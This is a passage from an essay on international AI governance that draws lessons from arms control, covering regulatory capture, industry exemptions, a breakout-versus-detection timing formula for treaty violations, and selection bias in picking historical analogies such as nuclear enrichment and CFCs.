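Regulators need industry's knowledge, so companies can shape the rules in their own favour. In the worst case, known as regulatory capture, a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control. The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates the risk of relying on industry, since Boeing did much of the safety checking itself and two of the planes later crashed.

Industry's help can also make a treaty possible, as it did with chemical weapons and CFCs, but companies may seek concessions in return. Vaynman and Volpe report that chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets.

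Companies can influence bans as well as safety regulation. They can lobby for exemptions, and the Montreal Protocol's exemption for chemicals used as raw materials now delays the recovery of the ozone layer. An established company may also welcome a ban on a rival's product. A regulator with its own testers and funding would depend less on the companies it supervises.

### Breakout from permitted work

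A safety regime lets states build up skills and equipment that they could later misuse. In 1957, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, the CIA warned in a report quoted by Vaynman and Volpe that a country with a large civilian nuclear programme would need little extra investment to start a weapons programme.

What matters is whether others can act in time:

*Time to breakout > time to detect it + time to respond*

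If a state needs 12 months to build a weapon, inspectors need one month to notice, and other governments need six months to act, there are five months to spare. If the state already has enriched uranium and needs only three months, the governments will act too late. A ban on enrichment lengthens the time a state needs to build a weapon, and better inspections shorten the time it takes to notice.

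Governments often take longer to respond to a violation than inspectors take to detect it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in a paper sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The response to North Korea partly fits this description, though fear of war also held governments back. Penalties agreed in advance could save time, but only if governments were willing to impose them.

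Permitting the work also lets inspectors watch it. In 1967, West Germany worried that Soviet spies might pose as nuclear inspectors. But it also saw that inspections would let Moscow check that West Germany was not building a bomb, which made a Soviet attack less likely. A ban that led people to do the work in secret would remove that reassurance.

### Favourable analogies

Supporters of regulation tend to compare a new technology with aviation, while supporters of bans tend to compare it with CFCs or blinding lasers. Critics of both can cite the Soviet biological weapons programme. Each comparison may be accurate, but people who have already chosen their conclusion can always find an example to fit it, so these comparisons are prone to selection bias.

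Vaynman and Volpe tried to avoid it by studying every weapons technology that met their definition, including those where talks had failed. Their definition still affects the results. They excluded parts of weapons, such as microprocessors, so their data contain no direct test of a treaty that counts chips. They also excluded technologies that only support other weapons, because states had little reason to limit them. Including these technologies would have made their theory look stronger than it deserved.

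It is fairer to decide which features matter before looking for a comparison. For AI, these might include how visible the work is, how many industries depend on it, whether a substitute exists and how much damage one violator could do. AI's data centres are relatively visible, like enrichment plants, but its finished models are easier to hide, like microbes. AI also has far more civilian uses than nuclear energy and no obvious substitute. No single precedent matches it on all these points.

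Even a complete list of past cases would contain no example of the worst failure a regime might have to prevent, because people can study only the technologies that civilisation has survived.
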